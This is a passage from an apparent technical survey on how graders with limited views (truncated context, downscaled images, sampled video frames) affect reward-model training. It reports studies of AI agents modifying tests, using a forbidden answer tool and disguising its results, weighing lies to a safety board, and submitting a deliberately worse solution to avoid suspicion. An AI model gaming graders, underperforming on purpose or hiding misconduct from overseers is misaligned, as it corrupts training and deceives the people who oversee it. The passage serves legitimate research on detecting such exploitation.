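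The judge in *OSWorld-Pro* receives the whole run. The benchmark has 305 computer tasks, such as building a spreadsheet and then a report and a slide presentation from it. In each task, the agent has to complete an average of 9.2 subgoals in order. For every step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal, which produced more than 67,000 labels. The paper mentions tasks with hundreds of steps, but the runs that people labelled averaged 55 steps and the longest had 149.

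The team first asked the judge a separate question for each combination of step and subgoal, which took thousands of calls for a long run. They then tried one call per step, with a record of the judge's earlier answers, but the calls had to run one after another and took too long. The final version puts the screenshot, reasoning and action from every step into one request. These requests can reach 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them. The Claude, Gemini and open-weight models they tried returned errors about the request size, the number of images or the context window.

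The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a second person who labelled the same runs independently. The first row shows the percentage of subgoals on which each agreed with the original labels about whether the agent had completed them. The other rows show scores out of 100 for individual steps, with yes and no labels given equal weight.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
|---|---|---|
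| Subgoal completed by the end of the run | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Step works on this subgoal | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Step completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

On completed subgoals, the judge was nearly as reliable as a person. That is much better than the 2025 judges, although the tasks and questions were different. The judge did much worse on feasibility. People considered the subgoal infeasible in about 15% of cases, and the judge did in only 5%. If training used these verdicts, an agent that correctly reported that a required file didn't exist might get no credit for it.

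Sending the judge everything doesn't guarantee that it will report side effects either. Its instructions cover only the listed subgoals and require it to assign every step to at least one of them where possible. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but also spent 59 consecutive steps on irrelevant actions. A judge with those instructions would have to assign these actions to some subgoal, even if they had done damage.

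Judging one run with GPT-5.6 Sol took about 145,000 input tokens and cost roughly $0.82. At that rate, grading a training batch of 1,024 runs would cost about $840. Grading the same batch with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model that agreed with people on 91.2% of subgoals, would cost about $52. Smaller screenshots might reduce the cost further but would lose detail (see the next section).

### When long runs get no score

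Some graders return no score for a run that exceeds their context window, instead of cutting the run to fit. This lowers the score rate, which is the share of runs that get a score.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, measured how the score rate affects selection. SWE-RM is a reward model for agents that fix bugs in real software projects. It reads the whole run and the proposed change to the code, then predicts whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no":

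r = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Here l_yes and l_no are the log probabilities of the two answers. The team trained the model on about 100,000 runs, using the projects' tests to label each one as resolved or unresolved.

They then collected 32 runs for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of this kind of work, and had the reward model pick one run per task. Without selection, the policy resolved 67.0% of tasks on average.

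| Reward model's window (tokens) | Score rate (%) | Tasks resolved by the chosen run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.5 | 66.8 |
| 32K | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| 64K | 88.3 | 70.6 |
| 128K | 99.5 | 73.0 |
| 256K | 100 | 74.4 |

With a context window of 32,000 tokens, the reward model could score an average of only four of the 32 runs per task, and selecting a run by its score was hardly better than picking one at random. Shum and colleagues explain that long runs did not fit in the window, so selection effectively discarded correct solutions that were long.

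The longest runs accounted for a disproportionate share of the gain from selection. A grader with a 64K window scored 88.3% of the runs but achieved only about half of the total gain. The likely reason is that harder tasks take more steps. Selection can help only on tasks that the agent solves in some runs but not others, and those tasks are probably harder than average.

Dropped runs probably don't explain the last row, though. Going from 128K to 256K added only 0.5% of the runs, or about 80 of 16,000, yet the chosen runs resolved seven more tasks. Eighty runs could make that difference, but at least part of it is more likely due to chance or some other difference between the setups.

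According to Shum and colleagues, a model with the 256K window needs about twice the GPU memory of one with a 32K window, and two A100 processors are enough to run it. They say the wider window hardly affects speed, because the model writes only one token. A longer run still takes more computation to read.

The 32K window had been reasonable not long before. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* by Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), the reward model had a 32K window, and the successful runs used for training averaged about 19,000 tokens. Agents then began to work for longer, so a developer who reuses an older grader with a newer policy should measure the score rate again.

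### What training could add

When a run goes unscored during selection, the only effect is that it can't be chosen, because selection doesn't change the policy. During training, the software has to handle the unscored run somehow, and the policy adapts to that handling.

Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at one task. Two fit the grader's window, a correct one that scores 0.9 and a wrong one that scores 0.2. The other six are too long to fit, though four of them are correct. The table gives the advantages under GRPO, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group.

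| Treatment of unscored runs | Short, correct | Short, wrong | Too long (six runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of zero | +2.58 | +0.21 | −0.47 |
| Left out of the group | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

If unscored runs count as zero, training reinforces the short wrong attempt and discourages four correct ones. The policy can then raise its score by keeping its runs short. It might read fewer irrelevant files, which would be an improvement, or stop running tests that print a lot. Over many updates, it could lose the habit of doing the long work that hard tasks need, while the score rate rose.

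If the software leaves unscored runs out of training, they aren't directly discouraged, but the policy learns only from attempts short enough to be scored. It also gains by letting a doubtful attempt run past the limit, as in He and colleagues' experiments with masked answers. The share of runs that get scored would then fall.

No experiment with SWE-RM tests these predictions, because Shum and colleagues compared context windows only for choosing among finished runs. They also trained policies with the reward model, but always with a limit of 128,000 tokens on the policy's runs. The reward was SWE-RM's score plus 1 if the agent resolved the issue, minus 0.5 if the run was unfinished, and the score alone otherwise. The policy trained on this combined reward resolved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained on the tests alone.

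The paper's other results show that how much a reward model improves selection can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. Two early versions of the reward model improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training went smoothly with the first and became unstable and collapsed with the second. Both had a 256K window, so window size didn't cause the difference. The second was worse at separating successful runs from failed ones across the whole range of scores, which matters little for picking a single winner but affects every update in training. The seven-point gain in selection between the 32K and 256K windows therefore doesn't show how much a wider window would help a policy in training.

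A developer can at least check for this problem by running the tests on every attempt, including those the grader couldn't score, and comparing how often successful and failed runs get a score. If successful runs get one less often, some work that deserves reward isn't receiving it. If the gap grows during training, or the overall score rate changes quickly, the policy may be adapting to the grader's context window.

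## Grading images and video at reduced resolution or from sampled frames

A grader that scores images usually receives a smaller copy of each one. The policy is typically a generator, a model that makes an image or a video clip from a written prompt. The reward model's own software resizes each image, so a training log can hold a full-size image even though the reward model scored a much smaller one.

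### How a picture reaches the grader

Many reward models for images build on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. *ReNO* (2024), a method for improving image generators, lists two popular ones, HPSv2 and PickScore, that use the same version of CLIP, ViT-H/14. The software first resizes the image to a square, usually 224 pixels on each side. The model divides the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 256 patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called features. It combines these into one list u for the whole picture. A second network produces a list v for the prompt, and the score depends on how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

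score = c · (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where c is a constant.

A third reward model, ImageReward, uses a different network, but *JoLT* (2026), a paper on generating large images, reports that all three models shrink their input to 224 by 224 pixels. The paper therefore gives their scores little weight. The scores didn't consistently match people's preferences, and they didn't all rank the same method first.

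Suppose the original image is 1,024 pixels wide. Resizing it to a width of 224 pixels divides every length by about 4.57, so a defect 4 pixels wide becomes 0.875 pixels wide. The resized copy has less than 5% as many pixels as the original, and each patch covers 64 by 64 of the original pixels.

A defect less than one pixel wide can still leave a trace. If the software averages neighbouring pixels, a 4-pixel black line on a white wall becomes a grey line with at most 88% of the original contrast. A defect's shape is harder to preserve. If the strings of a tennis racket are 4 pixels wide with 4-pixel gaps, the pattern repeats every 8 pixels in the original but every 1.75 pixels in the small copy, and a pattern needs at least two pixels per repetition to show up correctly. The grader may receive much the same grey area whether the strings are neat or smeared together. Random speckle also fades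 to about a fifth of its original strength, because each new pixel averages about 21 old ones.

If software shrinks a screenshot of an agent's work from 1,920 pixels wide to 768, letters 12 pixels high become less than 5 pixels high, and a judge may be unable to read an error message.

When a grader fails to mark down a flawed image, the flaw may have been lost in resizing, or it may have survived without lowering the score. A larger input can help only in the first case. To tell which happened, a developer can shrink a flawed image and a clean one exactly as the grader does, enlarge both copies, and ask someone to pick out the flawed one. Most studies of image rewards don't include a test like this, so their results usually fit either explanation.

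### When the grader misses part of the text, or the whole picture

CLIP also limits the text prompt, accepting 77 tokens and ignoring the rest. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 22,000 pairs of captions, which averaged 150 words. Each pair had a real caption and a copy with a detail changed, such as a red fence made blue. In 43% of the pairs, the change came after the 77-token limit, so CLIP gave both captions exactly the same score.

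Li, Fan and colleagues used CLIP to sort the pairs, not as the training reward. They then trained one small reward model on pairs where CLIP's score fell most and another on pairs where it didn't change. The two models did about equally well on a general benchmark (60.3% and 59.7%), but the first was better at detecting invented content (78.4% compared with 72.0%) and worse at judging reasoning (56.8% compared with 63.4%). Filtering training data by CLIP score may therefore change what a new reward model learns, depending partly on where in the caption an error falls.

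If a developer trained an image generator with a CLIP-based reward, the same cut would apply to long prompts. If a prompt mentioned a blue fence at its 120th word, that detail would not affect the score, so the generator would not be penalized for drawing a red fence.

Some graders of work about images don't receive the image. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about pictures, then used a stronger model to identify reward hacking. They first rewarded a 2-billion-parameter model for keywords in its answers. When they added a keyword check for visual evidence, its hacking rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7% on safety questions and from 30.6% to 36.7% on ambiguous ones. A keyword check can reward a model for naming objects whether or not they are in the picture. Using a vision-language model as the checker reduced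 hacking, but the team tested this on charts, so the two kinds of check aren't directly comparable.

### Artifacts that graders fail to penalise

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with four rewards. The first, HPS, predicts human preferences. The second uses an object detector to check for the requested objects, the third uses a language model to judge whether the picture matches the prompt, and the fourth combines HPS with the detector. All four trained generators produced structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

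The team then collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and one with artifacts, both for the same prompt. The table shows how often several graders preferred each kind.

| Grader | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
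| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did no better than guessing. Aesthetic Score, which rates visual appeal, scored the flawed image higher more often than chance would explain. The object detector usually scored both images the same, probably because it still detects a warped racket as a racket.

Low resolution is unlikely to be the main cause. Janus-Pro's images are only 384 pixels wide, so a 4-pixel flaw would still be about 2.3 pixels wide if a grader shrank the image to 224. Merged bodies are far larger than that. The larger artifacts almost certainly reached the graders and went unpenalised. Smaller ones may have been lost, but Hong and colleagues didn't test this by varying the resolution.

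The team added its own reward, ArtifactReward, which it computes by asking a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes", calculated in the same way as SWE-RM's. The team used about 200 example images to search automatically for the best wording of the question. ArtifactReward's lead in the table is partly expected, since the team designed it to tell such images apart.

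Adding it to the training reward helped in all five setups. With HPS, for example, the realism score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. But the original rewards alone had already raised realism from 0.36 in the untrained generator to between 0.41 and 0.49. So these rewards left artifacts in place, but the benchmark doesn't show that training with them made the images less realistic overall. The benchmark may also miss some of the same artifacts.

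Fine texture can also raise a score. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) reports that images from models trained for PickScore or HPSv2 often had too much detail, and that training for PickScore tended to add texture. Both graders score reduced copies of the images, so some effect of that texture must have survived the resizing for them to reward it.

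Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, come closest to showing a flaw that never reached the grader. They trained a fast image generator using the gradient of ImageReward, which indicates how to change an image to raise its score. The images developed fine noise that people could see, but another grader, HPSv2.1, didn't score them lower. The researchers suggest that HPSv2.1's resizing step hid the noise.

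That is plausible, since averaging weakens fine noise. But it explains only why HPSv2.1 didn't penalise the noise, not why training produced it. ImageReward also shrinks its input, so noise that disappeared completely in the resizing couldn't have raised ImageReward's score. Either some of the noise survived the resizing, or it was a by-product of other changes. Li, Feng and colleagues removed the noise without establishing its cause. They trained the generator with a second reward model that learned to copy ImageReward's preferences and scored the generator's compressed internal version of the image.

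### Charts and tables

Small errors matter more in charts, where a bar a few pixels too short represents a wrong number. In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code that redraws a chart or table. Software runs the code, and a grader compares the resulting picture with the original.

One common reward for this task uses DINO, a general vision model, to measure how similar the two pictures' features are. It gave one chart more than 0.99 out of 1 despite errors in the colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis. A reward that compares only the text gave 0.92 to a table with wrong headings and numbers.

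Visual-ERM is a reward model that lists each difference between the pictures and gives it a severity s. If the code runs, the reward is

R = 1 + (1 − Σs / largest Σs in the batch)

During training, the text and DINO rewards rose quickly and levelled off, while the Visual-ERM reward kept rising. Liu, Ding and colleagues interpret the plateau as reward hacking. But a reward that gives a flawed chart 0.99 can barely rise further, whether or not the policy is exploiting it, so scores on a separate chart benchmark are better evidence than the plateau.

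| Starting model | Before training | Trained with DINO reward | Trained with Visual-ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| VinciCoder-8B | 67.4 | 72.5 | 77.5 |

The coarse DINO reward produced about three quarters of Visual-ERM's gain for the first model and half of it for the second. Some of the gain came from code that ran without errors more often. On tables, however, training on the coarse rewards made the model worse. A coarse reward may be enough to correct large mistakes early on but offer little guidance about the small ones that remain.

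Liu, Ding and colleagues blame DINO's training, which teaches it to ignore small shifts in position. If so, the errors were present in the images DINO received but barely affected its score. They didn't compare scores at different image sizes, so they can't rule out that lost resolution also contributed.

### Rewards that score single frames

A video grader also has to work from a limited number of frames. A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames. If the grader receives eight evenly spaced ones, they are 15 frames apart, so a sixth finger that appears for three frames has a one in five chance of being in the sample.

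Some rewards score each sampled frame as a separate picture and average the results:

R = (1/k) · Σ r(x_t)

where x_t is a sampled frame and k is the number of them. The order of the frames makes no difference to this average. The highest possible score comes from finding the best single frame and repeating it for the whole clip, so the ideal video under this reward doesn't move at all.

An experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Reward-Forcing*, 2026) fits this prediction. They trained a video generator that produces a few frames at a time, in order. The generator first learned motion from another model's examples, then trained on ImageReward, which scores one picture at a time. When they applied ImageReward to randomly chosen frames, the degree of motion in the videos fell by more than 10 percentage points. Scoring only the last frame preserved motion better.

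Choosing frames at random doesn't let a grader see motion, because no single frame contains it. Random checks usually remove the incentive to neglect any one part of an output, but here they leave the incentive to neglect motion. When training scores only the last frame, earlier frames matter only through their effect on that one, so there is less direct pressure than with random frames to make every frame look like the same good photograph.

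Blur is another possible cause besides the missing motion, since moving objects often blur and ImageReward may score sharper pictures higher. *Reward-Forcing* doesn't compare ImageReward with a reward that responds to motion.

Motion can also collapse when the reward model receives the whole clip. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, trained a generator with a fixed reward model that scored a compressed version of the entire video. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a standard measure of motion fell from 68.1 to 27.8. They found that the generator's videos had moved away from the kind the reward model had learned to score. When they updated the reward model on the generator's latest videos, motion still collapsed in some runs. Motion stayed high when they also tied the generator's scores and features to those of real videos. So a loss of motion during training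 doesn't by itself show that the grader received too few frames.

### Does sending more frames help?

Reliably counting repeated movements in a video requires at least two frames per repetition, so faster movements need more frequent frames. *PushupBench* (2026) tested how well the model Gemini 3 Flash counts repetitions in exercise videos. The fit between its counts and the true counts (R²) rose from 0.61 at one frame per second to 0.82 at five, then fell to 0.73 at ten. The test did not involve grading, but a grader that checks repeated movements would face the same limit.

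In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested graders with pairs of videos that differ in one respect. In one test, they kept only 8 to 12 frames of a clip and held each until the next, so the motion stuttered. In another, they cut the clip into six segments and shuffled them. People preferred the original in 93% of the stuttering pairs and all of the shuffled pairs. VideoReward, the best specialised reward model, scored the original higher in 71.6% of the stuttering pairs and 60.8% of the shuffled pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

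They then varied how many frames the graders received, from 4 to 48. Four frames from a stuttering clip will probably all be different, so they show little sign of the stutter. With more frames, the repeats become obvious. VideoReward's accuracy rose by 24.6 points between four frames and its best setting, and two general models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, gained 18.9 and 16.2 points. Part of the problem for these graders was that they hadn't received the evidence.

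The results were different for shuffled clips, where the extra frames improved VideoReward by 16.9 points, to 66.1%, but made GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B worse by more than 6 points. The average gain across all eleven graders was only 1.5 points, and most made little use of the order of the frames even when they had more of them.

Training on pairs like these helped much more. Two reward models with the same design as VideoReward reached 84.9% and 89.5% accuracy on shuffled clips from prompts they hadn't trained on. But they had trained on the same kinds of alteration, so they could be less accurate on other timing problems.

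Studies also found small gains from higher frame rates. *RoboJudge* (2026) tested judges of generated robot videos at two, four and eight frames a second. The correlation between GPT-5.5's scores and the benchmark's ratings stayed at about 0.62. For a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 0.36 to 0.40 and then stopped improving. Training the smaller model for the task helped much more, raising its correlation to 0.72.

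In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a grader answered questions about the events in generated videos. At two, four and eight frames a second, the generators' average scores were 34.9%, 37.2% and 37.6%, and a five-second clip took up about 4,500, 9,000 and 12,200 tokens. The generators scored slightly lower at two frames a second, but going from four to eight used about a third more tokens and barely changed the scores. The scores don't show how accurate the grader was at each rate.

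*IsoVRBench* also trained a video generator with each of three reward models and asked people to compare the results. The generator trained with VideoReward won 43.3% of its comparisons, while those trained with the two new reward models won 55.4% and 51.2%. This suggests that a more sensitive grader can improve what a generator learns. But the new reward models had been trained on eight kinds of altered video, so the improvement may not have come from their sensitivity to frame order.

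For some tasks, a program can check every frame. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to make videos of a ball moving through a maze. Vision-language reward models worked badly because the generator learned to make convincing videos without solving the maze. The team replaced them with software that tracked the ball through the whole clip and compared its path with the correct one. The share of exactly correct paths rose from 33.3% to 61.1% on regular mazes and from 38.9% to 90.3% on mazes with traps, but fell from 56.9% to 47.9% on irregular ones. The new reward also used the known solution, so the gains can't be credited to the extra frames alone.

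## Testing whether a trained model exploits the grader's limits

Suppose a grader read only the start of each report during training, and the trained model's reports become careless after the first 4,000 tokens, where the grader stopped reading. This can happen for three reasons, which are hard to tell apart from the reports alone.

A model may do worse work in the text a grader can't see for three reasons. The first is drift. Text after the cut produces an average update of zero, so the model's habits there change through noise and the side effects of training on the earlier text. The second is shifted effort, where the model has learned to use most of a limited number of tokens or reasoning steps on the part that earns reward. The third is limit-aware neglect, where the model represents what the grader can see and takes less care with the rest. This is the most worrying of the three, because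 such a model could adapt to a new limit as soon as it learned of it, without further training.

Giving the grader the full text after training changes the scores but not the reports the model writes. To separate the possible causes of what the model writes, a developer has to either continue training with the grader seeing the full text or change only what the model believes the grader sees.

| Cause | Unseen part after training | Training continues with the full view | Only the model's belief about the view changes |
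|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Habits differ between runs, with no consistent direction | Improves gradually, like any newly rewarded skill | No consistent change |
| Shifted effort | Gets worse as the seen part improves | Effort gradually moves back, perhaps at some cost to the seen part | No consistent change |
| Limit-aware neglect | Gets worse wherever the model believes the grader can't see | May improve quickly once the model works out the new view | Neglect moves to match the new belief |

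One model can show all three. The developer also has to test the starting model, since any model might reasonably stop at page five if it finds out that nobody will read further. Comparing the two models shows whether training made the model more responsive to such information.

### Scoring the same outputs with two views

A simpler test shows whether there is anything to explain. The developer chooses a few hundred prompts from outside the training set and has the starting model and the trained model answer each one. The same grader then scores every answer twice, once with the training view and once with the whole output. If V is the average score with the training view and F the average with the full view, the change in the gap is

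ΔG = (V_after − F_after) − (V_before − F_before)

A grader may score whole reports lower than their openings for reasons unrelated to training, and subtracting the earlier gap corrects for this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which studies training with lists of criteria, uses the same reasoning. Every 20 training steps, it grades the policy's responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It treats a growing difference between their scores as the sign of reward hacking, because a fixed bias in either judge would shift that judge's scores by a constant and could not make the difference grow.

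That method changes the judge, so the gap it measures reflects both a limited view and weaker judgement. The two-view test changes only the text the grader sees. But a grader's bias doesn't always have a constant effect. If the grader favours long text and training makes the unseen part longer, the full-view score rises, which can hide a loss of quality. The full-view grader also has to be accurate on the full text, because if it overlooks late errors, the gap will stay small however many there are.

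For code, a developer can compare an agent's results on tests it can see with its results on tests it can't. *SpecBench* (2026) found that all the leading coding agents it tested passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking, but its hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check separately, so they are probably harder. It also compares finished agents, so its results don't show what training against visible tests changed.

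*Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. A genuine attempt with a bug can produce the same results as a program written to fool the tests. The paper uses a monitor to read each solution and look for specific signs of cheating, such as values copied from the visible tests.

### A worked example

Suppose each report has two equal halves and the grader reads only the first. For simplicity, let the full score be the average of the two halves. The developer tests both models on 400 prompts and gets these average scores out of 10:

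| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First half (training view) | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Second half | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Whole report (full view) | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Gap between views | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gap grew by 0.7. To get a confidence interval, the developer computes the change in the gap separately for each prompt. If those changes have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5 / √400 = 0.075, and the 95% interval is

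0.7 ± 1.96 × 0.075, or about 0.55 to 0.85.

The gap almost certainly grew, but the second half didn't get worse. If the second half's score had stayed at 5.6, the gap would have grown by 0.75 because the first half improved. If it had fallen to 4.6, the gap would have grown by 1.25. A growing gap therefore shows that the training score overstates the improvement, but it doesn't show that the model neglects the unseen part.

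The developer therefore also needs an interval for the second half. If the second half's change has a standard deviation of 2.5 across prompts, the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to +0.35, which rules out a large decline. Both intervals account for variation between prompts but not between training runs, so a result from one run might not appear in the next.

Averages over whole halves can also mislead, because the end of a report usually does a different job from the beginning. Comparing errors just before and just after the cut reduces this problem. Suppose readers check 1,000 factual claims from the last 500 tokens before the cut and 1,000 from the first 500 tokens after it, for each model:

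| | Wrong just before the cut | Wrong just after the cut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0% | 8.4% | 0.4 points |
| Trained model | 4.0% | 9.0% | 5.0 points |

The difference grew by 4.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 7.8 if the claims are independent. Claims from the same report often share a mistake, so it is safer to resample whole reports, which usually gives a wider interval. In this example, training halved the errors before the cut and had no clear effect after it.

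The readers have to find the cut's actual position in the saved inputs, since the grader's instructions may take up part of its limit. They can also compare errors around 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, where there was no cut. A similar jump there would suggest another cause, such as the usual layout of a report. Reports that end before 4,000 tokens can't be included in the comparison, so a change in length during training can also change which reports are compared.

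Rewards for text before the 4,000-token cutoff can teach a model a habit tied to position, which it can learn without representing the grader. So even a sharp jump at the cutoff doesn't prove that the model neglects later text because it is aware of the grader's limit.

### Training with the cut in different places

To test whether the cut caused the pattern, the developer can train several policies from the same starting model on the same prompts, with the grader's input cut at 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens, or not cut at all. Each setting needs several seeds. If errors start to rise near the cut in each group, the cut caused the rise. If they rise at about 5,000 tokens in every group, including the one with no cut, the model probably just finds long reports difficult.

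Repeating the runs with a larger output or reasoning budget helps distinguish drift from shifted effort, because the larger budget should shrink only a loss caused by shifted effort. The reruns of the story-question experiment changed what both the policy and the grader could read, so they were not a clean version of this test.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) recounts a similar comparison with OpenAI's o3-mini on coding tasks. When the grader checked only whether tests passed, the model learned to modify the tests, and cheating attempts reached nearly 80%. When the grader penalised tampering, the trained model did not cheat. The comparison shows that the grader's blind spot mattered, but not whether the model represented it. Modifying the tests raised the reward, so the model could have learned to do it through ordinary trial and error.

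### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Testing for limit-aware neglect means changing what a model believes about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, developed a way to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied a related behaviour, reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't require a model to represent a grader, since a model can skip difficult tests out of habit.

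They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users who prefer loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the team computed

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

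where R is the share of programs that used comprehensions. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents set the two parties against each other because, in early trials with only one party, models often inferred that everyone else shared its preference.

To check the method, the team trained three models to please a known party. The grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points on short Python tasks. The user-pleasing model gave weaker support for the method, because on three of four tests it also slightly favoured the grader on average. The team attributes this to weak training and to the original model already favouring the grader.

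They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3, all from before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less. If the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

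The team also tested beliefs about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either break the promise or fail the task. In the documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership rewarded task completion, and the other rewarded honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
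|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it trained on any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. The opposite belief made it mostly keep its promises. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint on a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

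Two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack also sided with the grader more than their unmodified versions did. On list comprehensions, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The grader used in their training accepted any solution that passed the tests, without checking how it passed, and both models learned to edit the test files. Training with a grader that misses this kind of cheating may therefore increase reward-seeking. But the comparison included no matched model trained with a grader that caught the edits, so the increase could also come from reinforcement learning on code in general.

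These experiments varied what the grader rewards, not what it can see. Someone could adapt the method by teaching one copy of the model that the grader reads only the first half of each report, and another copy that it reads only the second half. The documents for both copies should also say that users read the whole report, or a copy might neglect a half because it believes nobody needs it. If quality shifts toward the half each copy believes the grader reads, and shifts more in the trained model than in the starting model, that would be direct evidence of limit-aware neglect. A null result would be weaker evidence against it, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and the models didn't always recall the new beliefs while working.

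Stating the belief in the prompt worked badly as a measure, though it would be much simpler. Both early and late o3 checkpoints shifted towards a grader preference stated in the prompt, but the shift didn't consistently grow with training. Adding one short line to the prompt changed GPT-5.5's gaps from +19 and +40 points to −9 and −5. The team suspects that an explicit conflict makes capable models treat the prompt as a test and respond to what they think the tester wants.

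### Do models act on limits they know about?

There is little direct evidence that models neglect work they know a grader can't take in. In the closest experiment, a model was told that part of its work was unrecorded, but it hadn't been trained against a grader with that limit. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks with one test altered so that no correct solution could pass. Any pass was therefore a cheat, and every cheat was a special case written to satisfy the faulty test.

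Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks with the ordinary prompt. Adding "This session is recorded." reduced this to 6, as did telling it that a person would review the work. Telling it not to special-case tests, without mentioning an observer, reduced it to 1. The notices may therefore have worked partly by reminding the model of a rule rather than by making it expect detection.

Ghosh then gave Sonnet an extra command line, falsely described as unrecorded and unreviewed. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when the prompt mentioned only the recording and 24 in a new run with the ordinary prompt. It wrote none of the 4 cheats through the "private" command line. The experiment could easily have detected a return to the original level of cheating, but it had only a 41% chance of detecting a return halfway to that level. Using the "private" command line would also have done little to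 hide a cheat, since the special case would still be in the submitted program.

In a separate trial, Sonnet could edit the transcript file that a reviewer would read. It never opened or edited the file in 40 runs, even though the prompt named the file in half of them. The 95% upper limit on the true rate of editing is 8.8%. These results are some evidence against a strong tendency to exploit known gaps in oversight, but only for one model on short tasks.

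Transcripts from o3's training run show that a model can at least reason about such gaps. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI describe a test in which a late checkpoint had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It wrote, "This indicates they can't check", and considered lying, then reasoned that a hidden evaluation might compare the copy with the original answers. The model reasoned about oversight more often as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions on this test ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking in the training environments also remained very rare, so the reasoning didn't clearly lead to exploitation.

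Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was responding to what a checker might notice, but this single case doesn't show that a limited training grader caused the behaviour. The same researchers also report Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. A representation of the grader can therefore affect what a model does, but this finding doesn't show that the model represented limits on what the grader could see.

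There is stronger evidence that training can reward misconduct a grader doesn't see. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer search questions, rewarding only the final outcome. A forbidden tool gave access to the correct answers, and the models went from using it in under 1% of runs to nearly 100%. They passed off its results as those of ordinary web searches in only 5–15% of runs. One might expect more concealment if they had learned to hide what the grader couldn't see. Using the tool earned reward whether or not a model represented what the grader could see, so the experiment can't show which models did.

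## Choosing a remedy: a wider view, random checks or easier outputs

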